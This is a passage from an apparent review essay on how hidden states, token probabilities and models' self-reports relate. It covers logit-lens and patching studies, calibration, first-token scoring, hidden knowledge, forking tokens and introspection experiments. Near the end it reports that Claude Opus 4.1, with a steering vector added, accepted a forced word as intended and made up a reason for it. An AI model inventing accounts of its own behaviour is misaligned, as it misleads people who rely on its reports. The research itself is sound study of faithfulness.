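A final probability also doesn't reveal the effect of entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues described in 2024. These neurons adjust the spread of the distribution through the final normalisation. Suppose the toy model's hidden state has a third coordinate that no row of the unembedding uses, and a neuron sets it to 3.87. The vector (2, 1, 3.87) is twice as long as (2, 1, 0), so when the normalisation scales it back to the original length, the first two coordinates halve. The logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "time" drops from 0.665 to 0.506, as it would at a temperature of 2.

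A method that splits each logit into contributions from the model's parts, with the normalisation scale held fixed, would find no contribution from this neuron. Patching the neuron would reveal its effect, because the gap between "time" and "midnight" would halve. But someone who saw only the output could not tell whether the model had weaker evidence for "time" or the same evidence and a more active neuron.

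### Direction and length in the late layers

The toy neuron works by changing a vector's length before normalisation. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested the effects of hidden states' direction and length separately in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", with every combination of twelve intervals and twelve months. They took the month with the highest logit as the answer. Llama was right 95% of the time, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

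One intervention shifted the hidden state of a word in the question, for example from the average for "May" towards the average for "June". Another shifted the hidden state at the last position from the average for prompts answered "September" towards the average for a different answer. The outcome measured was the change in the logit difference between the new and the old answer. Shifting the question word worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the last position worked in the last third. By then, the model has apparently moved the relevant information out of the question's words.

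Haim and McNamee then changed only the direction of a hidden state, or only its length. Changing the direction at the last position still worked in the late layers, but changing the length failed at every layer and position. They explain this by treating length as an inverse temperature, which cannot change the ranking of the tokens.

That explanation leaves out the final normalisation, which removes most of the effect of length before the unembedding. It is also unsurprising that length-only changes failed, because each hidden state was given only the average length for the other month, which may have been close to its own. It is harder to explain why changing only the direction of the hidden states for the question's words failed even in the early layers, where adding a difference of averages had worked. The study covers a single task, so it is unclear whether the split at two thirds of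 the depth applies to others.

The researchers compared pairs of hidden states from different sentences in ordinary Wikipedia text. In the late layers, pairs separated by a smaller angle tended to produce more similar output distributions, while the straight-line distance between them had no stable relation to how similar the outputs were. The relation with angle disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words. This comparison shows only a correlation, unlike the interventions.

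### Effects on words still to come

All the measures so far apply only to the next token, so they can miss a change whose effect comes several words later. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a well-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The next token there was only the first word of the line, so its probabilities would not have shown these candidate rhymes.

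When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". They repeated this swap on 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the word they had added. The model usually wrote a sensible sentence leading up to the new word, so the change also affected the earlier words in the line.

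The 70% figure measures how often the model uses an inserted word as its rhyme, not how often it plans rhymes without intervention. The features come from a trained approximation of the model that leaves some of the computation unexplained. But because the researchers changed only internal values at the line break, the experiment is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe that finds "rabbit" there.

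*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) measures delayed effects by intervening on sparse autoencoder features in layer 15 of Gemma 2, each at the position where it was most active. It then computes the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the intervention at every later position. Of 16,384 features, 14,565 had a substantial effect on at least one generated token. The ratio of delayed to immediate effects separates features that act on the next token from those that mainly affect later ones, and a researcher who checked only the next token would underestimate the effects of features with a high ratio.

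Writing a rhyme requires planning because the last word limits the words before it, but a model can do a sum without planning ahead if it may write out its working. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models learned from three worked examples to write out the steps, finding first that B is 5 and then that A is 6, and they solved nearly all the problems.

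The researchers trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the first 10,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written steps began identified A only 18% of the time and B 51% of the time. During the steps, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the value. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Probes could identify values that needed no calculation, such as "B = 2", from the start. They could never reliably identify a number that was never needed, even though the problem contained enough information to compute it.

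The 51% for B is well above chance for guessing among ten digits, so the models may have done some of the simple sums in advance. To test whether these early sums affected the answer, Kudo and colleagues replaced blocks of hidden states, each covering one equation and four layers, with states from a different problem. They then counted how often the answer changed to that of the other problem. It often did when they replaced states in the written steps, especially in the most recent equation containing a needed value, but almost never when they replaced states in the original question.

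Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how the model reaches its answer. The design favours this result, because the researchers kept the text of the steps fixed while they patched. If the text already contains "B = 5", the model can take the 5 from there, and a change to the original question is unlikely to affect the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses its written steps when they are available, but not that it needs them to compute the answer. The researchers also limit their claim to simple arithmetic of this kind.

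Even here, the hidden states contained information missing from the final output. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong answer, the probes often found the right value at an earlier step, before the wrong one replaced it.

### Reading a sentence and answering about it

An intervention can also cut the connection between two parts of a text. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* to find out where an instruction takes effect. They gave Llama, OLMo and Qwen models an instruction such as "Does the given text make sense?", followed by a sentence to judge with "yes" or "no". The five tasks covered grammar, stereotypes, reasoning, world knowledge and beliefs about other people's beliefs.

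Linear probes predicted the correct judgment both from hidden states at the words of the sentence and from those at the words of the answer. Moving the instruction, or replacing it with examples, had little effect on what probes could recover from the sentence and a larger effect on what they could recover from the answer. Probe accuracy at the answer correlated with the model's own accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.62), but probe accuracy at the sentence did not (−0.15). Some of the correlation at the answer is expected, since a hidden state at the word "yes" presumably shows that the model has just written "yes".

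The researchers then stopped any later position from attending to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sentence and 3.0 at the answer. When they blocked only the sentence from attending to the instruction, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly control how a model expresses what it has encoded rather than what it encodes.

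The 58-point drop depends on how the researchers scored the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right "yes" or "no". With the instruction in place, average accuracy was about 66%, so blocking it left about 8%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 50%, so most of the answers must have been something else, as expected when the model can't access the instruction. Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" would have shown whether the model still made the right judgment. The result still supports the idea that information can stay in the hidden states when the output no longer expresses it, but it is weaker evidence about judgment than the size of the drop suggests.

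### Readable before steerable

The same gap between the information in a model's hidden states and its influence on the output appears during training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it compared whether a probe could read a target variable from the hidden states, whether the model's logits distinguished the right answer, and whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state made that answer more likely.

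A score of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model by step 1,000 of 143,000. The logits' scores rose much more slowly. In the largest model, their score went from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely in four early combinations and helped in one other. Xun concludes that features become readable long before anyone can use them to steer a model.

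The evidence for the first half of this claim is much stronger than for the second. With 48 tests, about two would cross the threshold by chance, so the five exceptions may not mean much. The steering vector had a length of only 1 and changed the answer's logit margin by at most 0.016, which changes the odds by 1.6%. That is below the smallest effect the experiment could detect in the two largest models. Troitskii and colleagues, by contrast, steered with vectors that could be longer than the hidden state. Xun reports that the other strengths he tried made no difference either, and that random vectors of the same length did no better.

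The way Xun scaled the effect of steering partly explains another of his findings, which he takes to mean that the models increasingly ignore the variable. In the final models, the effect stayed below 0.11% of the hidden states' natural variation along the probe's direction. That variation grew up to 57-fold during training, while the push stayed the same size. In the 12-billion-parameter model, a push of 1 was 26 times the natural variation at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. Dividing a tiny effect by a growing number gives a small ratio whatever the model does with the variable.

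Xun's tests also can't rule out that the models used the information, because a direction that steers a model poorly may still be part of its computation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) instead estimates when in training each feature begins to matter for performance on a task. Xun's planned tests of whether steerability appears at a certain size or stage were inconclusive. A smaller repetition on OLMo-2 gave a similar but weaker pattern.

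Part of the delay between hidden states and output may come from the output layer, which also has to learn. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers the incorrect "is" to "are". If the same hidden state passes through the unembedding from the end of training, "are" wins. If w is a token's row in the unembedding and h is the hidden state, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

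Δlogit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the unembedding, and the third from both together. A reader who has only the probabilities cannot separate the three terms.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's unembedding reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The first checkpoint Xun used, at 0.7%, falls within this period, so Xun's earliest results may partly reflect an output layer that was still changing. To test whether the unembedding's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in that speed. When the unembedding learned faster, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model's output expressed closed sooner, with little effect on final prediction quality. They trained each of these very small models only once.

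In fully trained models, too, the effect of steering depends on whether a concept aligns with the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured this alignment for 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. Across five models, peak alignment correlated strongly (0.86 to 0.91) with how far steering could move the output probability. In the middle layers, where researchers often steer, the concepts were present but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, such as layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B.

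## Token probabilities as measures of confidence and knowledge

Suppose a model gives someone's birth year with a token probability of 0.9. That probability amounts to 90% confidence in the year only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with that probability are right. Whether a model is likely to be calibrated depends on what its training rewarded.

### Text, answers and events

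*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three distributions that researchers often treat as one. A completion distribution describes how writers would continue a text, a response distribution describes which answers a model should give, and an event distribution describes what happens in the world.

Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so the event distribution gives heads a probability of 0.6. Writers may mention heads more often than that, and a model that imitates their text should do the same. But a model predicting the next toss should say "heads" every time. It will then be right 60% of the time, whereas saying "heads" only 60% of the time would make it right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The best response therefore has a token probability of 1. Even with a fair coin, a model asked to name a likely outcome can always say "heads"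 without making a mistake.

Different stages of training favour different distributions. Take a type of question on which a model's best guess is right 70% of the time and its second guess is right the other 30%, with nothing in the question to show which case applies. Let p be the probability of the best guess, with the rest on the second guess. Pretraining on text that contains the true answers penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the true answer's probability. The average penalty is

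−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for each correct answer instead maximises

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is largest at p = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits the shift towards 1 but doesn't remove the incentive.

Wagner and Abend argue that the overconfidence researchers often find in chat models is not a calibration failure, because the response distribution is not meant to match the chance of being correct. They discuss two models' possible answers to a question about an economist's birthday. One states a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that the speaker isn't sure. If neither model has a better guess, both should always give that date, so a token probability near 1 for the date is compatible with serious doubt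 about it.

Pretraining does not guarantee calibration either, because text is not a faithful record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models were biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Their argument concerns the size of a probability and leaves open whether higher probabilities go with better answers. A model that gives its correct answers an average probability of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95 is badly calibrated, but a user could still use the difference to choose which answers to check.

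### Coins, dice and cards

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) compared token probabilities with known chances in *Certain but not Probable?*. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", five times each, and told the models to respond only with the result. A second set of prompts added a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The table shows the average token probability of the model's answers for six of the requests, first without the cue and then with it.

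| Request | Probability if random | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.999 | 1.0 → 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.3 → 0.59 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 → 0.13 | 0.6 → 0.994 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.08 → 0.2 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.2 | 0.979 → 0.4 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.0027 | 0.36 → 0.028 | 0.6 → 0.6 |

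Every answer was valid, but its probability was too high. The cue often reduced the mismatch, though it made DeepSeek-Chat almost certain to choose the seven of hearts. Toney-Wails and Wails describe GPT-4.1's result for dates as nearly perfect because the probability is only about 0.025 too high, but that probability is also ten times the correct value.

Both models described the correct probabilities in separate conversations, so the value near 1 for "heads" doesn't show that they treat coins as always landing heads. Wagner and Abend's distinction offers an explanation, since "heads" is a valid response to the request and no single response can show whether the choice was random.

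The averages are rough because each prompt was tried only five times. DeepSeek-Chat's results for the die are also hard to reconcile. Without the cue, it rolled a 4 in all five attempts, which would happen only about once in 400 sets of five if a 4 had a probability of 0.3.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) had already found a mismatch when the prompt supplied the numbers. In one problem, someone draws blindly from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, so "red" should have a probability of 17/116, or 0.147. Chat models usually put more probability on the valid options than their base models did, and for GPT-4o the share was nearly 100%. But the split between those options did not follow the numbers, and it changed with the wording of the prompt. Toney-Wails and Wails left out the numbers to reduce such wording effects and still found the mismatch.

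### One answer in many wordings

A coin toss has short, standard answers. Most questions don't, and a model may divide its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10". According to Wagner and Abend, Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition in 2021. The probability of an answer is the sum over all its wordings:

P(answer) = Σ P(wording)

If two wordings of the same answer each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy over wordings is one bit, the same as for a fair coin, even though there is no uncertainty about the answer.

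*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. For one prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". For a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the combined probability of an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

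Grouping answers by meaning has become a common remedy. Toney-Wails and Wails describe an influential 2023 version, semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings instead of wordings and outperformed earlier measures on two question-answering datasets. Grouping is only a partial solution because some answers don't fit into one group. Wagner and Abend ask which group "probably heads" belongs in, and point out that a long answer can describe many events at once.

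### Stated probabilities and grouped phrases

Wagner and Abend propose prompting the model to state the probability itself, a method they call second-order prediction. A model that always predicts "heads" for the biased coin can still output 0.6 as the probability of heads. Training for accuracy no longer favours exaggeration, because 0.6 is the accurate answer. The method works only if the model's estimate is good.

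Wagner and Abend concede several objections to using stated probabilities. These are often poorly calibrated, although one study they cite found them better calibrated than estimates from token probabilities. Words and round numbers convey less detail than a full distribution. For a task such as writing a story, listing the possible outputs with their probabilities would take far too long. They attribute the poor calibration to the models' knowledge and reasoning and expect further training to reduce it. But developers would have to change the training data or the objective to correct the token probabilities.

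Dixon's results count against a general preference for stated probabilities over token probabilities. In one experiment, a model sorted 200 short market commentaries into four categories: high appetite for risk, low appetite for risk, mixed, and too little information to tell. Dixon compared the model's probabilities for the phrases naming these categories with the numerical probabilities it printed. The most probable category matched a manually checked label for 88.5% of the commentaries using phrase probabilities and 81.5% using printed ones. Phrase probabilities also did better on two measures that penalise confident mistakes. The labels did not depend on what the market did afterwards.

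In a second experiment, Dixon knew the exact probability of each of three hidden states. For each of two OpenAI models, he used 240 scenarios to fit a correction that converts phrase probabilities into estimates of these exact values, then tested it on 100 others. The corrected estimates were close to the true distributions, and regions designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. Before the correction, the spread of the phrase probabilities was almost uncorrelated with the true uncertainty.

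That last result supports Wagner and Abend's warning against reading raw token probabilities as event probabilities. Because the correction worked, the information must have been recoverable, much as a probe recovers information from a hidden state. Fitting such a correction requires examples with known answers, and it may not transfer to other subjects. Presenting the same evidence in a different order still changed the estimates.

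### When the first token is not the answer

Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by reading the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This takes much less work than generating and interpreting a full answer. But an instruction-tuned model, one trained to respond to requests, may start its reply with "The", "Sure" or a refusal instead of one of these letters.

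Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.95 as the first token, "B" has 0.03 and "C" has 0.01. The evaluator records B, the most probable option letter. But the model will usually write "The correct answer is" and may then give "C" the highest probability. The two rankings can differ because they come from different hidden states. The token "A" causes another problem because it can also begin an ordinary sentence.

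*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote and found that the scores badly misrepresented those answers. The scores also depended more on the format of the prompt and favored particular options more strongly. The mismatch matters most on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse in its text although one option letter still scores above the others. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more stable than first-token scores when the questions were altered. In one of the tested models, Mistral, the first token matched the written answer, and the two were about equally stable.

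These findings may not apply to every score based on probabilities. *My Answer is C* tested only first-token probabilities and calls for similar tests of methods that score a complete answer.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start their solutions to school arithmetic problems with different tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995. The 20th-ranked token was about three million times less probable, yet starting with it hardly changed how often the model solved the problem. In the base version, the probabilities were more evenly spread, and accuracy fell from 70.0% with the first-ranked token to 55.3% with the 20th. The first token's probability therefore carried some information about success in the base model, but in the instruction-tuned model it mostly reflected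 the model's usual way of starting a solution.

### Knowledge that output scores miss

A model might also give a correct answer a low probability even though its hidden states distinguish that answer from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and define it through rankings. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute

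K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs. If a scoring method ranks five of them correctly, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K can be computed for any score, so it allows a direct comparison between scores from token probabilities and scores from hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on the model's output.

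They tested three output scores. The first is the probability of the complete answer. The second is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length, so an answer with four tokens at 0.5 each scores 0.5 instead of 0.0625. For the third, they showed the model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "True". The internal score came from a linear probe trained to identify correct answers from the hidden states.

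The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. They used another language model to grade the answers as correct or incorrect.

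The internal score ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. A gap of this size would mean, for example, an internal K of 0.7 against an output K of 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and the researchers leave explaining this difference to future work.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The correct answer may still have had a nonzero probability, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be missing from 1,000 samples about 90% of the time. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding. Accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the samples had included the correct answers that the probe would have ranked first.

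This is good evidence that common output scores miss usable information, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four subjects, while the output scores had no such training. Under the definition, the internal score must also beat every possible output score, but the experiment included only three. Since a full list of token probabilities usually determines the normalised last hidden state, a classifier trained on the complete list could in principle match any probe that reads only that state. The 40% gap therefore measures what a trained probe adds to the usual scores, and the full output distribution may still contain the information.

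### Predicting mistakes from the first token

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied how early a classifier can predict that an answer will be wrong. They tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. A classifier using a hidden state at the first token of the answer predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy.

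That figure should be compared with a baseline, because if a model is usually right, guessing that it is right every time will score well. Averaged over the six models, the classifiers scored 74% on both tests, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 63% on TriviaQA and 62% on MMLU. The gain varied widely. On TriviaQA, it was 21 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 6 for Llama 3 8B. The scores may be slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each model.

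Liu and colleagues also built classifiers from summaries of token probabilities. They applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the spread of the distribution, the rank of the token the model wrote and its negative log-probability. They measured how often a classifier scores a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, classifiers using the lens summaries averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 for those using hidden states. The summaries did better even though they contain only a few numbers per layer and hidden states contain thousands, but they had the advantage of covering positions throughout the answer.

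The most useful summaries came from the final layer, where the lens gives the model's real output probabilities. Yet in every model, a classifier using only the earlier layers did better than one using only the final layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that earlier states can contain more information about correctness. But the earlier layers supplied many times more measurements, so the result does not show that any single earlier layer is more informative than the output.

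In a related experiment, output probabilities did about as well as internal measurements. Liu and colleagues gave four of the models a helpful passage for each trivia question and a version with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one. Checking which passage made the correct answer more probable identified the helpful one in 84.8% of cases, compared with 79.2% for a measure based on hidden states and attention. When the other passage was irrelevant instead of false, the probability method identified the helpful passage in 76.6% of cases and the internal measure in 84.3%. The probability method works only when the correct answer is already known.

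Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that enough final logits could reveal an object's colour as well as the best hidden state could. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran the corresponding test for correctness, which would train one classifier on the full final logits and another on the hidden states, using the same examples.

### A single token that changes the answer

A model's confidence can change as it writes out its reasoning. By the time it reaches "Therefore, the answer is", the earlier text may leave only one plausible continuation. The final token then has a probability close to 1, even if the model could easily have reached another answer.

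Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this on GPT-3.5. They generated one response to a question, then went back to each position in it and tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations for each token and recorded the final answers. The expected distribution of answers at position t is

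oₜ = Σ p(w) oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of token w and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after it. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a certain answer 90% of the time, while the other has 0.4 and leads to it 10% of the time, the answer's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Sampling the first token raises it to 0.9, and sampling the second lowers it to 0.1. Bigelow and colleagues call such a position a forking token.

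One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations from the first part of the response most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. When the model named the actress, it wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. If that token was "Robin" instead, the final answers were completely different. Measuring confidence at the first token would have given about 40%, while measuring it at the last token would have given about 100%.

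Other forks occurred at words with no obvious importance. In an arithmetic problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption", and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both answers were wrong. Banning a word can have the same effect.

Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks and looked for positions where the distribution of answers changed abruptly and stayed different. They found at least one such position in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of four names, in 43% on MMLU and in none on a simple coin task. They also estimated the probability of sampling a whole response without choosing any token that greatly shifted the likely outcome. This averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

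Those low averages may partly be noise. The average on the coin task was only 20%, although the other analysis found no abrupt changes there. The two measures can differ because the second also counts alternatives that the original response did not take. But the researchers sampled only 30 continuations for each alternative and weighted each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. A single continuation could therefore dominate the result. The actress example is more convincing because the fork coincides with a clear factual choice.

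Bigelow and colleagues studied one older model, and analysing a single response took about a million tokens. They suggest that hidden states might predict forks without this much sampling. They interpret the forks as a sign that the model often settles on its answer while writing instead of planning it in advance. Anthropic's rhyming experiment found planning in a different model, so how much a model plans may depend on the task.

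### The same text under different prompts

The probability a model assigns to a fixed text depends on what the prompt asks for. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They recorded each token's probability as the model wrote the poem and again when they fed the same poem back after a different prompt. One prompt was a reworded request to write the poem. Another presented the poem and asked for a rating, though the researchers never had the model generate one.

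Rewording the request changed a token's probability by 0.010 on average, and asking for a rating changed it by 0.034. The original and reworded requests were almost identical, which made the contrast look larger. With four more varied writing prompts and three prompts asking for a rating or opinion, switching from writing to judging changed the probability 1.8 times as much as switching between writing prompts. The ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1 in all five models tested, including three instruction-tuned ones.

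The changes were largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the model had more of it as context. In Llama, probabilities under writing and judging prompts still correlated at about 0.97 to 0.98, compared with about 0.99 or higher between writing prompts. The prompt therefore shifted the probabilities without greatly changing which tokens were likely. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how meaningful a difference of this size is.

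They interpret the shift as a counterpart to the human difference between producing language and understanding it. A simpler explanation for part of the shift may be that a request for a rating is normally followed by a rating, which makes any poem less likely there, especially in its first few words. But the differences were equally large for a judging prompt that ended with "Here is the poem:", which leads naturally into a poem. This counts against the simpler explanation, unless the marker for the assistant's reply came between that prompt and the poem.

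Under either explanation, a token probability measures how well a word continues a particular conversation. Two probabilities can be compared as signs of confidence only if the prompts ask for the same kind of response. Even then, differences in the opening words and the available wordings can affect the comparison. Marklová and colleagues tested only short poems and models with seven to nine billion parameters, so the shift could be larger or smaller for factual answers.

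## What models report about their own outputs

A user can ask a model what probability it gave a word, but the model never receives its own token probabilities, because the decoder passes on only the token it selects. Later positions cannot attend to the last hidden state, which goes only to the output layer. To report a probability, the model has to work it out again from the text or from what its earlier layers computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own internal states.

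### Answers about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what 21 open models answered about sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and computed

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible replies. When a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged the results over both sentence orders to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

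Every model beat chance whether it was scored by its answers or by its probabilities, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. On the 294 pairs where the models differed most, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

Even a strong correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities would not show that the answers draw on those probabilities, since any two models proficient in English will agree about many sentences. Song and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with every other model's probabilities. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The most similar models compared were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their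 random starting weights.

Song and colleagues found that, after they adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of its near-copies. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, had the same result for Wikipedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random words.

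These prompts asked about English, however, so a model could answer them without estimating its own probabilities. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, prompted grammar judgments were more accurate than judgments based on sentence probabilities, so copying those probabilities would have lowered the models' scores. The experiment shows that a model's answers about language are not reports of its probabilities, but it provides less evidence about whether a model could estimate those probabilities if asked.

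### Predicting its own answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own responses. A typical question was what the second character of the model's response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u", without writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same questions about the first, and tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

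The trained models also learned something about the probabilities of their answers. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. The training data contained only the most likely answer to each question, yet Llama's average error on such probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training a different model to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3.

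Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers computing the answer and later layers extracting the requested character from it. This requires the model's own weights but no record of an earlier state. It would explain why the models could not predict properties of their own long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, since one pass through the layers cannot produce a whole review.

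Song and colleagues object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison lacks a control model nearly identical to the one tested. The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about themselves and Song and colleagues did not. Even ordinary fine-tuning may help a little. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B learned to start its responses with particular words, it became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in its training data. The paper attributes the improvement to a learned association between prompts and answers.

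### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models consult their earlier states. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether the reply was intentional or an accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

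A model could judge that "bread" was unintended by rereading the conversation and finding it an odd reply, or by checking what it had been about to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the hidden states before the forced word. The vector was the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average state for other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for it.

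The text was the same with and without the vector, so the verdict must have depended partly on stored internal states. Adding the vector after the forced word had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the models could still repeat the original sentence, which makes it less likely that the vector had overwritten what they read.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the vector reduced disavowals most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and to a lesser degree in many of the older models. In Opus 4.1, it worked best just past the network's midpoint. The count somewhat overstates acceptance because it includes replies in which the model claimed the word and then took the claim back.

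Lindsey proposes that attention compares the written word with a stored prediction. The model's new answer is reasonable, since a model in the altered state would have been more likely to say "bread". But the experiment compares an unrelated word with a planted one, so it does not show that a model can distinguish a word it gave a probability of 0.01 from one it gave 0.2.

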